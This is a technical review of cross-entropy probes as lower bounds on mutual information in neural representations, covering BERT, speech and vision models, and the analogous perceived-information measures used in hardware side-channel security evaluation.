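The experiments used two main kinds of fixed vector. FastText builds a word's vector partly from its character sequences, so a new word's vector partly resembles those of known words with the same ending. The "one-hot" control gives every word its own vector, trained along with the probe, so a word missing from the training set has only a random vector. The table shows part-of-speech results for four languages, in bits. The gain is relative to fastText and is calculated from unrounded figures.

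| Language | Training / test words | Label entropy | BERT cross-entropy | BERT bound | fastText cross-entropy | One-hot cross-entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 203,762 / 24,958 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 3.38 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Basque | 72,869 / 24,335 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 2.81 | 0.29 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 37,769 / 10,023 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 2.67 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Marathi | 2,997 / 412 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 2.41 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 0.14 |

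For English, BERT's vectors carry at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits of entropy in the part-of-speech tag, apart from sampling error. The lower bound for fastText vectors, which don't depend on context, is 3.22 bits, so most of this information comes from the word itself. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that part-of-speech tagging isn't a very informative test of how BERT uses context.

Dependency labels depend more on the sentence, and BERT's gain over fastText was positive in all eleven languages. It ranged from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 in English, where the BERT bound was 4.03 of a possible 4.48 bits. They wrote that BERT encodes at most 12 percent more information than the baseline. But 12 percent is the largest of their estimates, and the true gain could be higher, because the difference between two lower bounds can be above or below the true difference.

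### What the negative gains reveal

Six of the eleven part-of-speech gains were negative, although one of them, for Telugu, rounds to zero. These can't be true differences. Each estimate equals

true gain + fastText gap − BERT gap

Since the true gain is at least zero, an estimate of −0.13 bits in Turkish means the BERT probe's gap was at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's. So more than a third of the BERT probe's 0.36 bits of cross-entropy came from errors in its probabilities rather than real uncertainty about the tag.

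Pimentel and colleagues blame the limited training data, and a rough calculation suggests that this is enough to explain the result. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, and fastText's usually have 300. With 13 tags and the Turkish training set, the parameter-counting formula d/(2n) gives a linear probe an estimation error of about 0.18 bits on BERT and 0.07 bits on fastText. The difference of 0.11 bits is close to the 0.13 bits they observed. Their probes were deep and regularised, so the agreement may be partly luck. But the three languages with the most training words, Czech, Korean and English, all had positive gains, which is consistent with their explanation.

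The one-hot results show how large the gap between the bound and the true mutual information can be. If no two words share a fastText vector, one-hot and fastText vectors both identify the word, so their true mutual information with the tag is the same. Yet the fastText bound is 0.65 bits higher in Turkish and 1.10 bits higher in Tamil. These differences come entirely from the gaps. Reading the bounds as measurements would wrongly suggest that fastText vectors contain far more information about Turkish grammar than one-hot vectors do.

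A negative gain also gives a better bound for BERT if the fastText vector is a function of the BERT vector, because every lower bound for fastText is then a lower bound for BERT. In Turkish, the fastText bound is 3.03 − 0.23 = 2.80 bits, which raises the BERT bound from 2.67 to 2.80 bits. In Basque, the same step raises it from 2.81 to 2.88 bits.

For English, one can show that the true gain is positive. In an appendix, Pimentel and colleagues count how often each word has each tag, which gives a plug-in estimate of 0.26 bits for the uncertainty about the tag given the word. Such estimates are too low on average. The BERT probe's cross-entropy of 0.23 bits is, on average, at or above the uncertainty given the BERT vector. Context therefore adds at least about 0.03 bits, apart from sampling error. In the other ten languages, the BERT probe's cross-entropy is higher than the plug-in estimate,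 so the same comparison can't show whether context adds anything.

### Sampling error in the smallest language

Pimentel and colleagues report neither error bars nor how much the loss varies from word to word. This hardly matters for most of the languages, because a test set of 10,000 words or more probably keeps the standard error near 0.01 or 0.02 bits. The Turkish gain of −0.13 is far too large to be due to the choice of test words.

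The Marathi test set has only 412 words, and the sampling error of its cross-entropy can be estimated roughly. The BERT probe tags 83 percent of the words correctly. If its loss is 0.25 bits on each of these and 3.25 bits on each of the others, which reproduces the average of 0.76, the standard deviation is 1.1 bits, or perhaps 1.4 if the losses also vary within each group. Dividing by √412 gives a standard error of 0.06 or 0.07 bits, so a 95 percent interval for the cross-entropy would be roughly 0.76 ± 0.13. Dependence between words in the same sentence would widen the interval.

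If the two probes' losses in Marathi have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their difference is again about 0.07 bits, so the estimated gain of 0.14 bits is only two standard errors from zero. Retraining on a different 2,997 words could also change the estimate, so the Marathi figures don't show whether BERT's context helps in that language.

### Why a bound can rise through the layers

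Choi and colleagues found that a linear probe's bound rises towards the middle of the speech model XLS-R, even though a layer's complete set of activations can't carry more information about a label than an earlier layer's complete set. This limit follows from the data-processing inequality, because each layer takes its whole input from the one before.

They used the smallest XLS-R model, which has 24 transformer layers, and recordings in six languages. Removing rare labels left 76 words and 99 phonemes (the distinct sounds of speech). They extracted the audio of each word or phoneme, ran it through the model and averaged each layer's vectors over time. A linear probe then predicted the label from the average. They compared this with fine-tuning, in which the later layers serve as part of the probe.

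For words, the linear bound was highest in the middle layers. Suppose, for illustration, that it rose by 1 bit between layers 5 and 12. The true information didn't rise, so the gap between it and the bound must have shrunk by at least 1 bit. The network had rearranged information it already carried into a form that a linear probe could use. A fall after the peak is harder to interpret, because the later layers may have lost information or only stored it in a less linear form.

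A layer's average vector isn't a function of the previous layer's average, so the true information in it can rise with depth. For example, an early average might lose the order of the sounds, while a later layer could encode that order in every vector, so that averaging preserves it. The explanation in terms of the gap still works if one treats the averaging as part of the probe and compares the bound with the information in the whole layer. Probes on single words in a language model have the same problem, because each layer can bring in information from other positions.

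The higher bounds from fine-tuning show that the later layers kept word information that the linear probe had missed. On the five layers where Choi and colleagues tested it, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units gave bounds between those of the linear probe and fine-tuning. They plot the curves but don't quantify how much flatter they become. Even the fine-tuning curve falls steeply near the end, where few layers remain to fine-tune and the probe reduces to a linear one, so part of that fall comes from a growing gap between the bound and the mutual information.

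The shape of the linear bound's curve also depends on the labels. With phonemes, the bound didn't peak in the middle layers and tended to rise with depth. With words, the peak gradually disappeared as Choi and colleagues made the task easier by removing more of the rare words, while the fine-tuning bound stayed at roughly the same share of the label entropy. A peak in a linear curve therefore doesn't locate the layer where a model "stores" words.

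Choi and colleagues suggest measuring a layer's quality by how widely it separates the classes. They prove a bound for two equally common labels that a linear boundary separates perfectly. If the correct label's score always exceeds the other's by a margin of more than d, the loss on every example is below ln(1 + e^(−d)), which is less than e^(−d) nats. The gap between the mutual information and the probe's lower bound is therefore also less than e^(−d) nats. However, multiplying the probe's weights by ten multiplies d by ten, so with unlimited weights the gap can shrink toward zero for any separable layer. The margin can rank layers only if the researcher limits the size of the weights.

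By the data-processing inequality, a lower bound for one layer also holds for every earlier layer. If the bound is 3 bits at layer 5 and 4 bits at layer 12, then layer 5 as a whole carries at least 4 bits. The best bound for a layer is therefore the highest value at that layer or any later one. A curve redrawn with these values never rises with depth.

### Measuring which features belong together

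In June 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues used the bound on image models in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. They asked whether a network shown a red square and a blue circle represents only the four features, or also which colour goes with which shape. They call the second kind of information "binding".

Their main test used eight colours and eight shapes, which make 64 possible objects. Each image contained 18 of them, without overlap, in six colours and six shapes. The label O was a list of 64 yes-or-no answers, one for each possible object. Because they generated the images themselves and every permitted combination was equally likely, they could count the combinations exactly. The test set had 131 choices of colours and shapes, with about 8.06 billion sets of objects for each, so the label entropy was 39.9 bits.

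No probe could learn billions of separate labels from 39,200 training images, so they trained a chain of small probes. Each one predicts whether a particular object is present, given the network's vector and the correct answers for all the earlier objects:

q(o|z) = q(o₁|z) · q(o₂|o₁,z) · q(o₃|o₁,o₂,z) · …

Here z is the network's representation. The product is a proper probability distribution over complete lists, so the proof of the cross-entropy bound applies. Its loss is the sum of the probes' losses. (The paper gives the number of probes as 49, but the test has 64 objects, and the reported losses and accuracies fit 64 better.)

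They applied this to DINOv2-Large, a vision model that produces one summary vector for the whole image and one for each small patch.

| Vectors | Probe | Test cross-entropy (bits) | Bound (bits) | Share of label entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Linear | 34.2 | 5.7 | 14% |
| Summary | Quadratic | 22.0 | 17.9 | 45% |
| Summary | Deep network | 20.6 | 19.4 | 48.5% |
| All patches | Attention | 3.1 | 36.8 | 92% |

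The 36.8 bits can exceed the 34-bit ceiling that McAllester and Stratos proved for distribution-free lower bounds from 9,800 samples, the size of the test set, because Huang and colleagues know the label entropy from the design of the images. The label entropy is also an upper limit, so the patch vectors carry at most 39.9 bits about the labels and, apart from sampling error, at least 36.8.

The summary vector could encode anywhere from 19.4 to 39.9 bits of binding information. Huang and colleagues conclude that it encodes less than half of the binding information, which assumes that the deep probe recovered nearly all of what the vector encodes. They argue that the deep probe did only slightly better than the quadratic probe, which has about a fiftieth as many weights. This makes their conclusion plausible, but a different kind of probe might still recover more. The linear probe missed at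 least 13.7 bits on the same vector.

Part of what a weak probe misses here is the dependence between objects, which has nothing to do with the network. An image always contains exactly 18 objects in six colours and six shapes. Guessing each object separately, without looking at the image, would give a loss of about 55 bits, 15 more than the label entropy. A probe has to learn these rules before its bound can reach zero. When Huang and colleagues removed the earlier answers from the quadratic probes, the loss rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits and the bound fell to 12.6.

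They also estimated the binding information beyond what the features alone explain by subtracting the estimated feature information. The result is a difference of two lower bounds, so it could be too high. For the deep probe they report 13.9 bits. The feature information can't exceed the features' entropy of 7.0 bits, so a safe lower bound is 19.4 − 7.0 = 12.4 bits. For the patch vectors, the same correction lowers the figure from 31.0 to 29.8 bits, which hardly changes the conclusion that the patches carry a lot of binding information.

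Huang and colleagues don't know the exact label entropy of Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, so they estimate it by assuming that objects appear independently. Cars and roads tend to appear together, so this assumption can make the entropy estimate too high, and the information estimate with it. The information estimates for photographs, between 40 and 47 percent of the entropy, are therefore not guaranteed to be lower bounds, unlike those for synthetic data.

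They report no confidence intervals, but sampling error is probably small. If the total loss varies between images with a standard deviation of 5 bits, its standard error over 9,800 images is only 0.05 bits. They also note that the model may not use the information their probes can decode.

### Phonemes in noisy speech

In *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement*, Han, Lee and Lee (2026) used the bound to choose between layers. They added noise to recorded English and trained a three-layer probe to predict the phoneme from the vectors of HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2, three widely used speech models. The test recordings contained noise not used in training. The bound was highest in layers 9 to 11 and fell at every layer as the noise increased.

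They then trained a weighted average of the layers to maximize the bound, which corresponds to the encoder step in Barber and Agakov's algorithm. For WavLM, the bound was 3.57 for layer 11 alone and 3.61 for the weighted average. It reached 3.68 when the weights could change over time, but that version also had more training data. The paper doesn't state the unit. English has about 40 phonemes, so the mutual information could be at most 3.69 nats, or 5.32 bits. A bound of 3.68 nats would mean almost perfect recognition in heavy noise, so the figures are probably in bits, unless the label set was much larger. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals, so the 0.04 difference between layer 11 and the weighted average is hard to interpret.

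Another experiment tested whether more phoneme information helps with a practical task. A separate network used the vectors to clean up noisy speech, and a speech recogniser transcribed the result.

| Vectors given to the cleaning network | Bound | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, layer 11 | 3.47 | 7.10% |
| HuBERT, average tuned for sound quality | 3.30 | 6.63% |
| HuBERT, average tuned for phonemes | 3.49 | 6.09% |
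| wav2vec 2, average tuned for sound quality | 3.08 | 6.25% |
| wav2vec 2, average tuned for phonemes | 3.32 | 6.49% |

With HuBERT, tuning for phonemes gave the highest bound and the fewest errors. But layer 11 alone had a higher bound than the average tuned for sound quality, and it led to more errors. With wav2vec 2, tuning for phonemes raised both the bound and the error rate. A probe can show that the vectors contain information about the phonemes, but another network may not be able to use that information as well as the probe, and it also needs other information about the sound.

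### Sentences and pitch, where the label entropy is unknown

Huang and colleagues could count their possible labels, but nobody can count all possible sentences. *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (2025) gives a lower bound on the information that a language model's embedding E carries about a whole sentence S. For a sentence with tokens t₁ to tₙ,

I(S;E) ≥ Σ I(tᵢ;E) + H(S) − Σ H(tᵢ)

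The last two terms correct for information that tokens share, which the sum would otherwise count several times. In the binding experiment, the corresponding correction is about −15 bits. For sentences, the correction depends on H(S), which is unknown, and using a language model's loss in place of H(S) could make the result too high.

Studies of prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, have a similar difficulty. *Using Information Theory to Characterize Prosodic Typology* (2025) estimates how much the words reveal about the pitch curve. Pitch is continuous, so there are no labels to count, and the study uses the difference-of-entropies estimator. *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context* (2025) and *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) also replace both entropies with model-based upper bounds, so all three estimates can be too high or too low.

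*What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (2025) measures how much prosody and text reveal about properties of meaning, such as sarcasm. With a short list of labels, researchers can estimate the label entropy from label counts and keep the lower bound. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a perfect probe would teach us about language and not about the representation. This does not undermine these prosody studies, whose subject is language rather than a particular network.

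*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) computes its main estimates of mutual information from counts of discrete variables, usually with a correction for the plug-in bias, rather than from a probe's loss. This avoids the gap between a probe's bound and the true mutual information. However, plug-in estimates of mutual information tend to be too high, and no correction removes the bias exactly, so the results are not lower bounds.

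### A language-like task with exact probabilities

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model with four hidden states. The process moves randomly among these states, and each state produces visible symbols with known probabilities. Bayes' rule then gives the exact probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

X fitted a linear map from the activations to these exact probabilities and measured the average KL divergence between the two on new sequences. If the probe's outputs are proper probabilities, then

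cross-entropy = H(state | symbols so far) + average KL divergence

The activations can't carry more information about the state than the symbols do, so the divergence is an upper limit on the probe's gap. When the symbols revealed the state fairly clearly, the divergence was 0.029 nats (0.042 bits), assuming the paper's figures are in nats. In the hardest setting it was 0.003 nats, but the symbols revealed so little about the state that even a probe that ignored the activations would have had a small divergence. X's probe learned from the exact probabilities, whereas an ordinary probe learns from one observed label per example and would probably have a larger gap.

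X repeated the test on untrained transformers and got nearly the same results, 0.032 nats in the easiest setting and 0.003 in the hardest. A map from the last four symbols did as well or better. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that training taught the network to track hidden states. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) similarly found that a linear probe could recover the intermediate results of a natural algorithm for arithmetic from a transformer that does the task, but could recover many of them fairly well even before training.

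A network can also carry information that its outputs don't reflect. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested language models on prompts containing sequences generated by hidden Markov models. For most combinations of language model and hidden Markov model, trained readouts from the activations came closer to the true probabilities than the language model's final predictions did.

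### Why few studies give bits with an interval

Few studies of language models report a mutual information bound in bits with a confidence interval. Pimentel, Choi, Han, Huang and their colleagues published bounds without intervals. Many recent studies report R², the share of a numerical target's variance that the probe explains. *Represented Is Not Computed* reports an R² of 0.96 for two of its quantities, with 95 percent intervals from 0.95 to 0.97.

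R² sometimes converts to bits. If the target has a Gaussian distribution, a researcher can turn the regression into a probe by predicting a Gaussian around each fitted value. The cross-entropy bound is then

−½ log₂(1 − R²) bits

where R² is the expected value on new data. An R² of 0.6 gives at least 0.66 bits, and 0.96 gives at least 2.32 bits. The relation between target and activations doesn't have to be Gaussian. But if the target itself isn't, its entropy is lower than the formula assumes, and the result can be too high.

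A figure in bits would still need context. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what simple inputs already predict, and the ceiling is the best possible prediction from the full input. In one experiment, transformers had to combine the results of several simulated studies, and both limits were known exactly. When Garg changed the kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78 percent of the distance between floor and ceiling before the change and 82 percent after it, so the lower R² reflected less informative data rather than a worse representation.

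Garg also re-examined four well-known claims about what probes find in language models: the locations of places, the state of an Othello board, whether a statement is true, and a user's demographic groups. Some of the claims held up against a floor computed from the text alone, but the text largely explained others. In Pimentel and colleagues' study, fastText serves as the floor, though both the floor and the BERT estimate contain unknown gaps.

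Some studies plot the standard deviation rather than a confidence interval. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) tracks usable information through the layers of several models. This quantity is defined relative to a chosen probe family, so it can rise with depth without violating the data-processing inequality. The shaded region around each curve extends one standard deviation from the mean, which shows how much the values vary but not how precise the estimate of the mean is.

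In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe on a language model's activations predicted which physics questions the model would handle unreliably. It scored 0.033 higher than a simple baseline that used the uncertainty of the model's output. The paired 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141. Because this interval included zero, the study couldn't show with its 135 groups of questions that the probe predicted better than the baseline, despite the higher score.

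Intervals for cross-entropy can miss their targets more often than their nominal level implies. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) compares statistical models by the difference in their cross-entropies on new data and checks the method on simulations. At six of twelve settings, the nominal 95 percent interval contained its target in fewer than 90 percent of the simulated datasets. Researchers who publish intervals for a probe's cross-entropy could check them the same way, using labels drawn from known probabilities on real activations.

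## Upper and lower estimates in hardware security testing

Most probing studies report only a lower bound, so readers can't tell whether more training data would have raised it. Hardware security testers handle the same problem by plotting an upper estimate next to the lower one.

An encryption chip's power use varies slightly with the values it is processing. To find out whether this reveals a secret, testers record the chip's power use or electromagnetic radiation many times while it works with secret values that they know. Each recording, called a trace, is a vector of measurements. The testers then train a model to predict the secret value from the trace, and estimate how many bits leak per trace. This is the same as training a probe, with the trace as the representation R and the secret value as the label Y. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025) describes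 the secret's distribution as simple, for example uniform, and under the testers' control. The label entropy of a uniformly random byte is exactly 8 bits, so testers don't have to estimate it.

Testers want a figure in bits because they can use it to calculate a limit on how quickly anyone could learn the secret. Ito, Ueno and Homma explain in *Perceived Information Revisited II* (2024) how this limit follows from Fano's inequality. Recovering a random byte with certainty takes 8 bits, and m traces provide at most m times the mutual information of one trace. If a chip leaks 0.1 bits per trace, recovery therefore takes at least 80 traces. Béguinot, Rioul and colleagues (2025) derive similar limits for other measures, such as the median rank of the correct value in a list of guesses. Measuring these ranks directly takes longer when a chip is better protected, so a formula based on mutual information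 saves time.

### The same quantities under other names

Renauld and colleagues introduced the cross-entropy bound to this field in 2011 as "perceived information". Masure, Cassiers and colleagues added learnable information and training information in *Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators* (2023).

| Term in hardware testing | Definition | Equivalent for a probe |
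|---|---|---|
| Perceived information | H(Y) minus the model's expected cross-entropy | Cross-entropy bound |
| Learnable information | Highest perceived information in a model family | Mutual information minus approximation error |
| Training information | H(Y) minus the training loss of the best-fitting model in the family | Label entropy minus the lowest possible training loss |
| Hypothetical information | Mutual information if the fitted model were the true distribution | Rarely used |

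Ito and colleagues add two quantities between perceived and mutual information. Effective perceived information is the bound after temperature scaling. Latent perceived information is the mutual information between the label and the model's output, which is the most that any recalibration could achieve. They prove that

perceived ≤ effective ≤ latent ≤ mutual information

One step of the published proof has a reversed inequality, but the result is correct. The rescaled probabilities depend only on the model's output, so the proof of the cross-entropy bound still works with the output in place of R.

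### Why the two figures bracket the learnable information

Perceived information can't exceed learnable information, which is by definition the highest value in the family. The upper limit comes from the training data. Take any model m in the family, chosen without looking at the data. Its average loss on the training data is, on average over training sets, equal to its expected cross-entropy. The best-fitting model's training loss is never higher than m's on the same data. So the expected training information is at least the perceived information of m. This is true for every m in the family, so

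perceived information ≤ learnable information ≤ expected training information

The argument requires only that each training example come from the true distribution. The examples don't have to be independent, so the argument also covers words from the same sentence.

If the examples are independent, the expected training information never rises as the training set grows. The loss of a model fitted to N examples equals its average loss over the N smaller sets formed by leaving out one example at a time. A model fitted to one of these smaller sets does at least as well on that set, so smaller training sets give training information that is at least as high on average.

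The training information from a single training set can still be too low. In the earlier coin example, a perfect probe gives the likelier label a probability of 0.9, and the mutual information is 0.531 bits. Suppose the family contains every probe that gives the likelier label the same probability for both values of R, so the learnable information is also 0.531 bits. With ten training examples, the training information averages 0.615 bits. But in 26 percent of training sets, two or more examples have the unlikely label, and the training information is 0.278 bits or less.

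### An upper estimate of the mutual information itself

Bronchain, Hendrickx and colleagues (2019), in *Leakage Certification Revisited*, had already proposed an upper estimate that doesn't depend on a model family. It is the hypothetical information of the empirical distribution, which gives each combination of trace and secret value its frequency in the data. This equals the training information for a family that includes every possible conditional distribution. That family's learnable information is the mutual information, so the estimate is on average at least as high as the mutual information.

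The estimate requires counting, so it has the usual problem of too many cells. If each of the D measurements in a trace has a resolution of ω bits, there are B = 2^(ωD) possible traces. Masure and colleagues show that with Q equally likely secret values and N recorded traces, the average excess over the mutual information eventually approaches

BQ / (2N) nats

The simulation used 16 secret values and a resolution of 4 bits. By the formula, reducing the excess to 0.01 nats takes about 13,000 traces with one measurement per trace and about 52 million with four. With 100 measurements per trace, there would be 10¹²⁰ possible traces, so nearly every recorded trace would be unique and the estimate would stay at the full label entropy.

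The estimate's random variation around its average doesn't grow with D, the number of measurements per trace. Increasing D therefore makes the estimate too high without making it noisier, so repeating the calculation on new data wouldn't reveal the error.

Bronchain and colleagues suggested computing hypothetical information from a fitted model instead, such as a Gaussian, and conjectured that this would be an upper limit on the model's perceived information. The coin example shows that this can fail. The underconfident probe, which gives the likelier label a probability of 0.8, has a perceived information of 0.478 bits. Its hypothetical information, which is what the mutual information would be if the probe's probabilities were true, is lower, at 0.278 bits. For the overconfident probe, which gives a probability of 0.99, the hypothetical information is 0.919 bits.

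Masure and colleagues found a counterexample in a more realistic simulation of a two-bit secret protected by masking, in which the chip splits the secret into two parts that each look random on their own. For each secret value, the measurements followed a mixture of several bell curves, but the model fitted only one. When the noise was strong enough to blur the curves together, the hypothetical information and the perceived information both converged to the mutual information. With less noise, both stayed below it, and the hypothetical information could be either above or below the perceived information. An online explainer, CESCA Lab's *side-channel analysis*, still describes hypothetical information as an upper bound on mutual information, but this is true only of the empirical version, and only on average.

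### How fast the two curves converge

Masure and colleagues prove that perceived information falls short of learnable information by an amount that shrinks roughly as model complexity divided by the number of training traces. The table gives the rates without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Model | Shortfall with N training traces |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on polynomials of degree k (k = 1 or 2) | QD^k / N |
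| Multilayer network with L layers and W weights per secret value | QWL / N |
| Gaussian templates with a separate covariance for each value | QD² / N |
| Gaussian templates with a shared covariance (proved for Q = 2) | QD / N |

A Gaussian template is a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the traces for one secret value, and Bayes' rule turns the templates into probabilities for each value. The rates assume that the model family includes the true distribution and, for logistic regression and neural networks, that the measurements and weights are bounded. Without the first assumption, the general error bound for logistic regression and neural networks shrinks only as √(complexity/N).

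The expected training information approaches the learnable information from above, also at a rate of 1/N. Masure and colleagues prove this only for finite families that include the true distribution, and argue that it extends to the models they use. The random variation between training sets shrinks more slowly, as 1/√N. In practice, the average excess over the learnable information is usually much larger than this variation until N is very large.

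These results agree with the d/(2n) approximation, which applies to both curves and so makes the interval between them d/n. The guarantees are much weaker. For a linear model of a one-byte secret, with one measurement per trace and 10,000 traces, the formula from Masure and colleagues allows a shortfall of 64 nats at 95 percent confidence, even if all measurements and weights have a size of at most 1. The label entropy is only 5.5 nats, and the d/(2n) approximation gives a shortfall of 0.026 nats. The rate is useful for extending a measured curve to larger training sets, but the constants, which Masure and colleagues call reasonably small, are too large for planning an experiment.

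### Experiments with 10,000 to a million traces

Masure and colleagues first simulated two chips with a one-byte secret. One chip was unprotected, with a single noisy measurement per trace. The noise had ten times the variance of the signal, so the mutual information was about 0.07 bits by a Gaussian approximation. The other chip used masking, with two measurements per trace and much less noise.

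On the unprotected chip, they compared logistic regression, Gaussian templates with a shared covariance, and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. For the masked chip, they used quadratic logistic regression and Gaussian templates with separate covariances, because a linear model can't combine the two parts of the secret. They trained the network for 10,000 passes over the data with no penalty on large weights, to get as close as possible to the lowest training loss.

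In both simulations, the gap between the curves shrank in proportion to 1/N across training sets whose sizes varied by more than a factor of 100. This was true even when both curves were still far from their limits, and also for the two simpler models of the masked chip, whose families don't include the true distribution. The network had higher learnable information on the masked chip than either simpler model, but needed at least 100 times as many traces to train.

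They then used 500,000 real traces from an unprotected chip, 450,000 for training and the rest for testing. Each trace had 1,250 measurements, of which they kept 100. They tested whether linear models could extract more than 0.1 bits per trace. They concluded that 100,000 training traces were enough to rule this out, and that a tester could have predicted this number from about 10,000 traces by assuming the interval shrinks as 1/N.

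Counting parameters gives a similar answer for the logistic regression, which used 20 coordinates computed from the 100 measurements. It has 255 × 21 = 5,355 free parameters, so the expected interval is about 0.77 bits with 10,000 traces and 0.08 bits with 100,000. At 100,000 traces, the upper curve would be only about 0.04 bits above the learnable information.

For Gaussian templates, the upper curve has less theoretical support. The bracketing proof requires a model that minimises the training cross-entropy, and fitting a mean and covariance to the traces for each secret value generally doesn't do this. In the experiments, the templates' curves behaved much like those of logistic regression.

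### Why the upper curve doesn't limit the mutual information

A tester can compare both curves with the largest leak that a security standard allows. If the lower curve is above this limit, the chip fails, barring sampling error. If the upper curve is below the limit, Masure and colleagues describe the security as guaranteed, but this guarantee covers only models from the chosen family and holds only on average over training sets. In their conference slides, they list the lost connection to mutual information as a drawback.

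Masking shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the secret is one random bit x, and the chip handles a random bit r and a second bit that is 1 when x and r differ. A noiseless trace that contains both bits determines x, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But each bit alone is independent of x, and the best linear logistic model gives both values of x a probability of ½ for every trace. As the training set grows, both curves for the linear family converge to zero. A quadratic model can multiply the two bits and recover almost the whole bit.

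In *Leakage Certification Made Simple*, Chowdhury, Roy and colleagues (2024) object that all these quantities give only loose bounds, and are biased and slow to estimate. They propose subtracting McAllester and Stratos's cross-entropy bound from a direct estimate of the mutual information. The difference estimates how far a model is from the best possible one, not just the best in its family. In simulations with few measurements per trace, their nearest-neighbour estimator came closer to the true value than the earlier methods. On real traces from an unprotected chip, with 30 selected measurements, their method indicated that two deep networks were far from optimal.

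This estimator addresses the right question, but it does not guarantee a bound. It converges to the true value with unlimited data, but with finite data it can be too high or too low. If it is too low, a poor model appears close to optimal. Nearest-neighbour methods also did badly with many coordinates in the benchmark by Foresti and colleagues, so they may work for 30 measurements but not for the 768 coordinates of a language encoder.

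### Drawing both curves for a probe

A researcher can train a linear probe on increasing amounts of data and plot two curves, the label entropy minus the test loss and the label entropy minus the training loss. If the curves have nearly met, more data would hardly raise the bound, and only a different probe family or better calibration could. If they are far apart, more data might help, and the expected gain is at most the distance between them. An error in the label entropy moves both curves by the same amount, so it doesn't affect this comparison.

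For the linear probe with 16 tags and 768 coordinates, the expected interval is 0.23 bits with 72,869 training words. Narrowing it to 0.02 bits would take about 830,000 words.

*How Many Traces Suffice?* (Nouraniboosjin and Ganji, 2026) makes a similar distinction for ranking secret values. Its guarantees separate failures caused by too little data from failures that more data can't fix, where the model's scores barely distinguish the correct value from the others.

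The upper curve requires the lowest training loss that any probe in the family can reach. As Masure and colleagues explained in an earlier talk, this means training without regularisation or early stopping. Most probes use one or the other, so their training loss can be too high for the upper curve. The lower curve allows both, so a researcher can train two probes from the same family, one regularised to do well on new data and the other fitted to the training data as closely as possible. Alternatively, the researcher can define the family in advance to include only probes whose weights stay within a fixed limit.

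The upper curve isn't informative when there is too little data. A linear probe can usually fit the small Marathi training set of Pimentel and colleagues perfectly, so the training information would be the full label entropy of 3.17 bits. Deep probes have the same problem with much larger training sets.

Training a deep probe can also stop at a loss above the minimum. Linear probes don't have this problem because their training loss has no local minima other than the lowest point, so a good optimiser can get as close to that point as the researcher wants. *Strive to Fail*, a Delft thesis on deep learning in hardware testing, lists instability and sensitivity to training settings among the method's drawbacks.

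Stopping training above the minimum loss matters more as the training set grows, because the gap between the upper curve and the learnable information shrinks. For a probe with one hidden layer of 50 units and about 39,000 parameters, trained on a million words, the d/(2n) approximation puts the expected training information only 0.03 bits above the learnable information. If training stops at a loss 0.05 bits above the minimum, the supposed upper limit falls about 0.02 bits below the learnable information. Restarting from different random weights and keeping the lowest training loss reduces this risk but can't rule it out.
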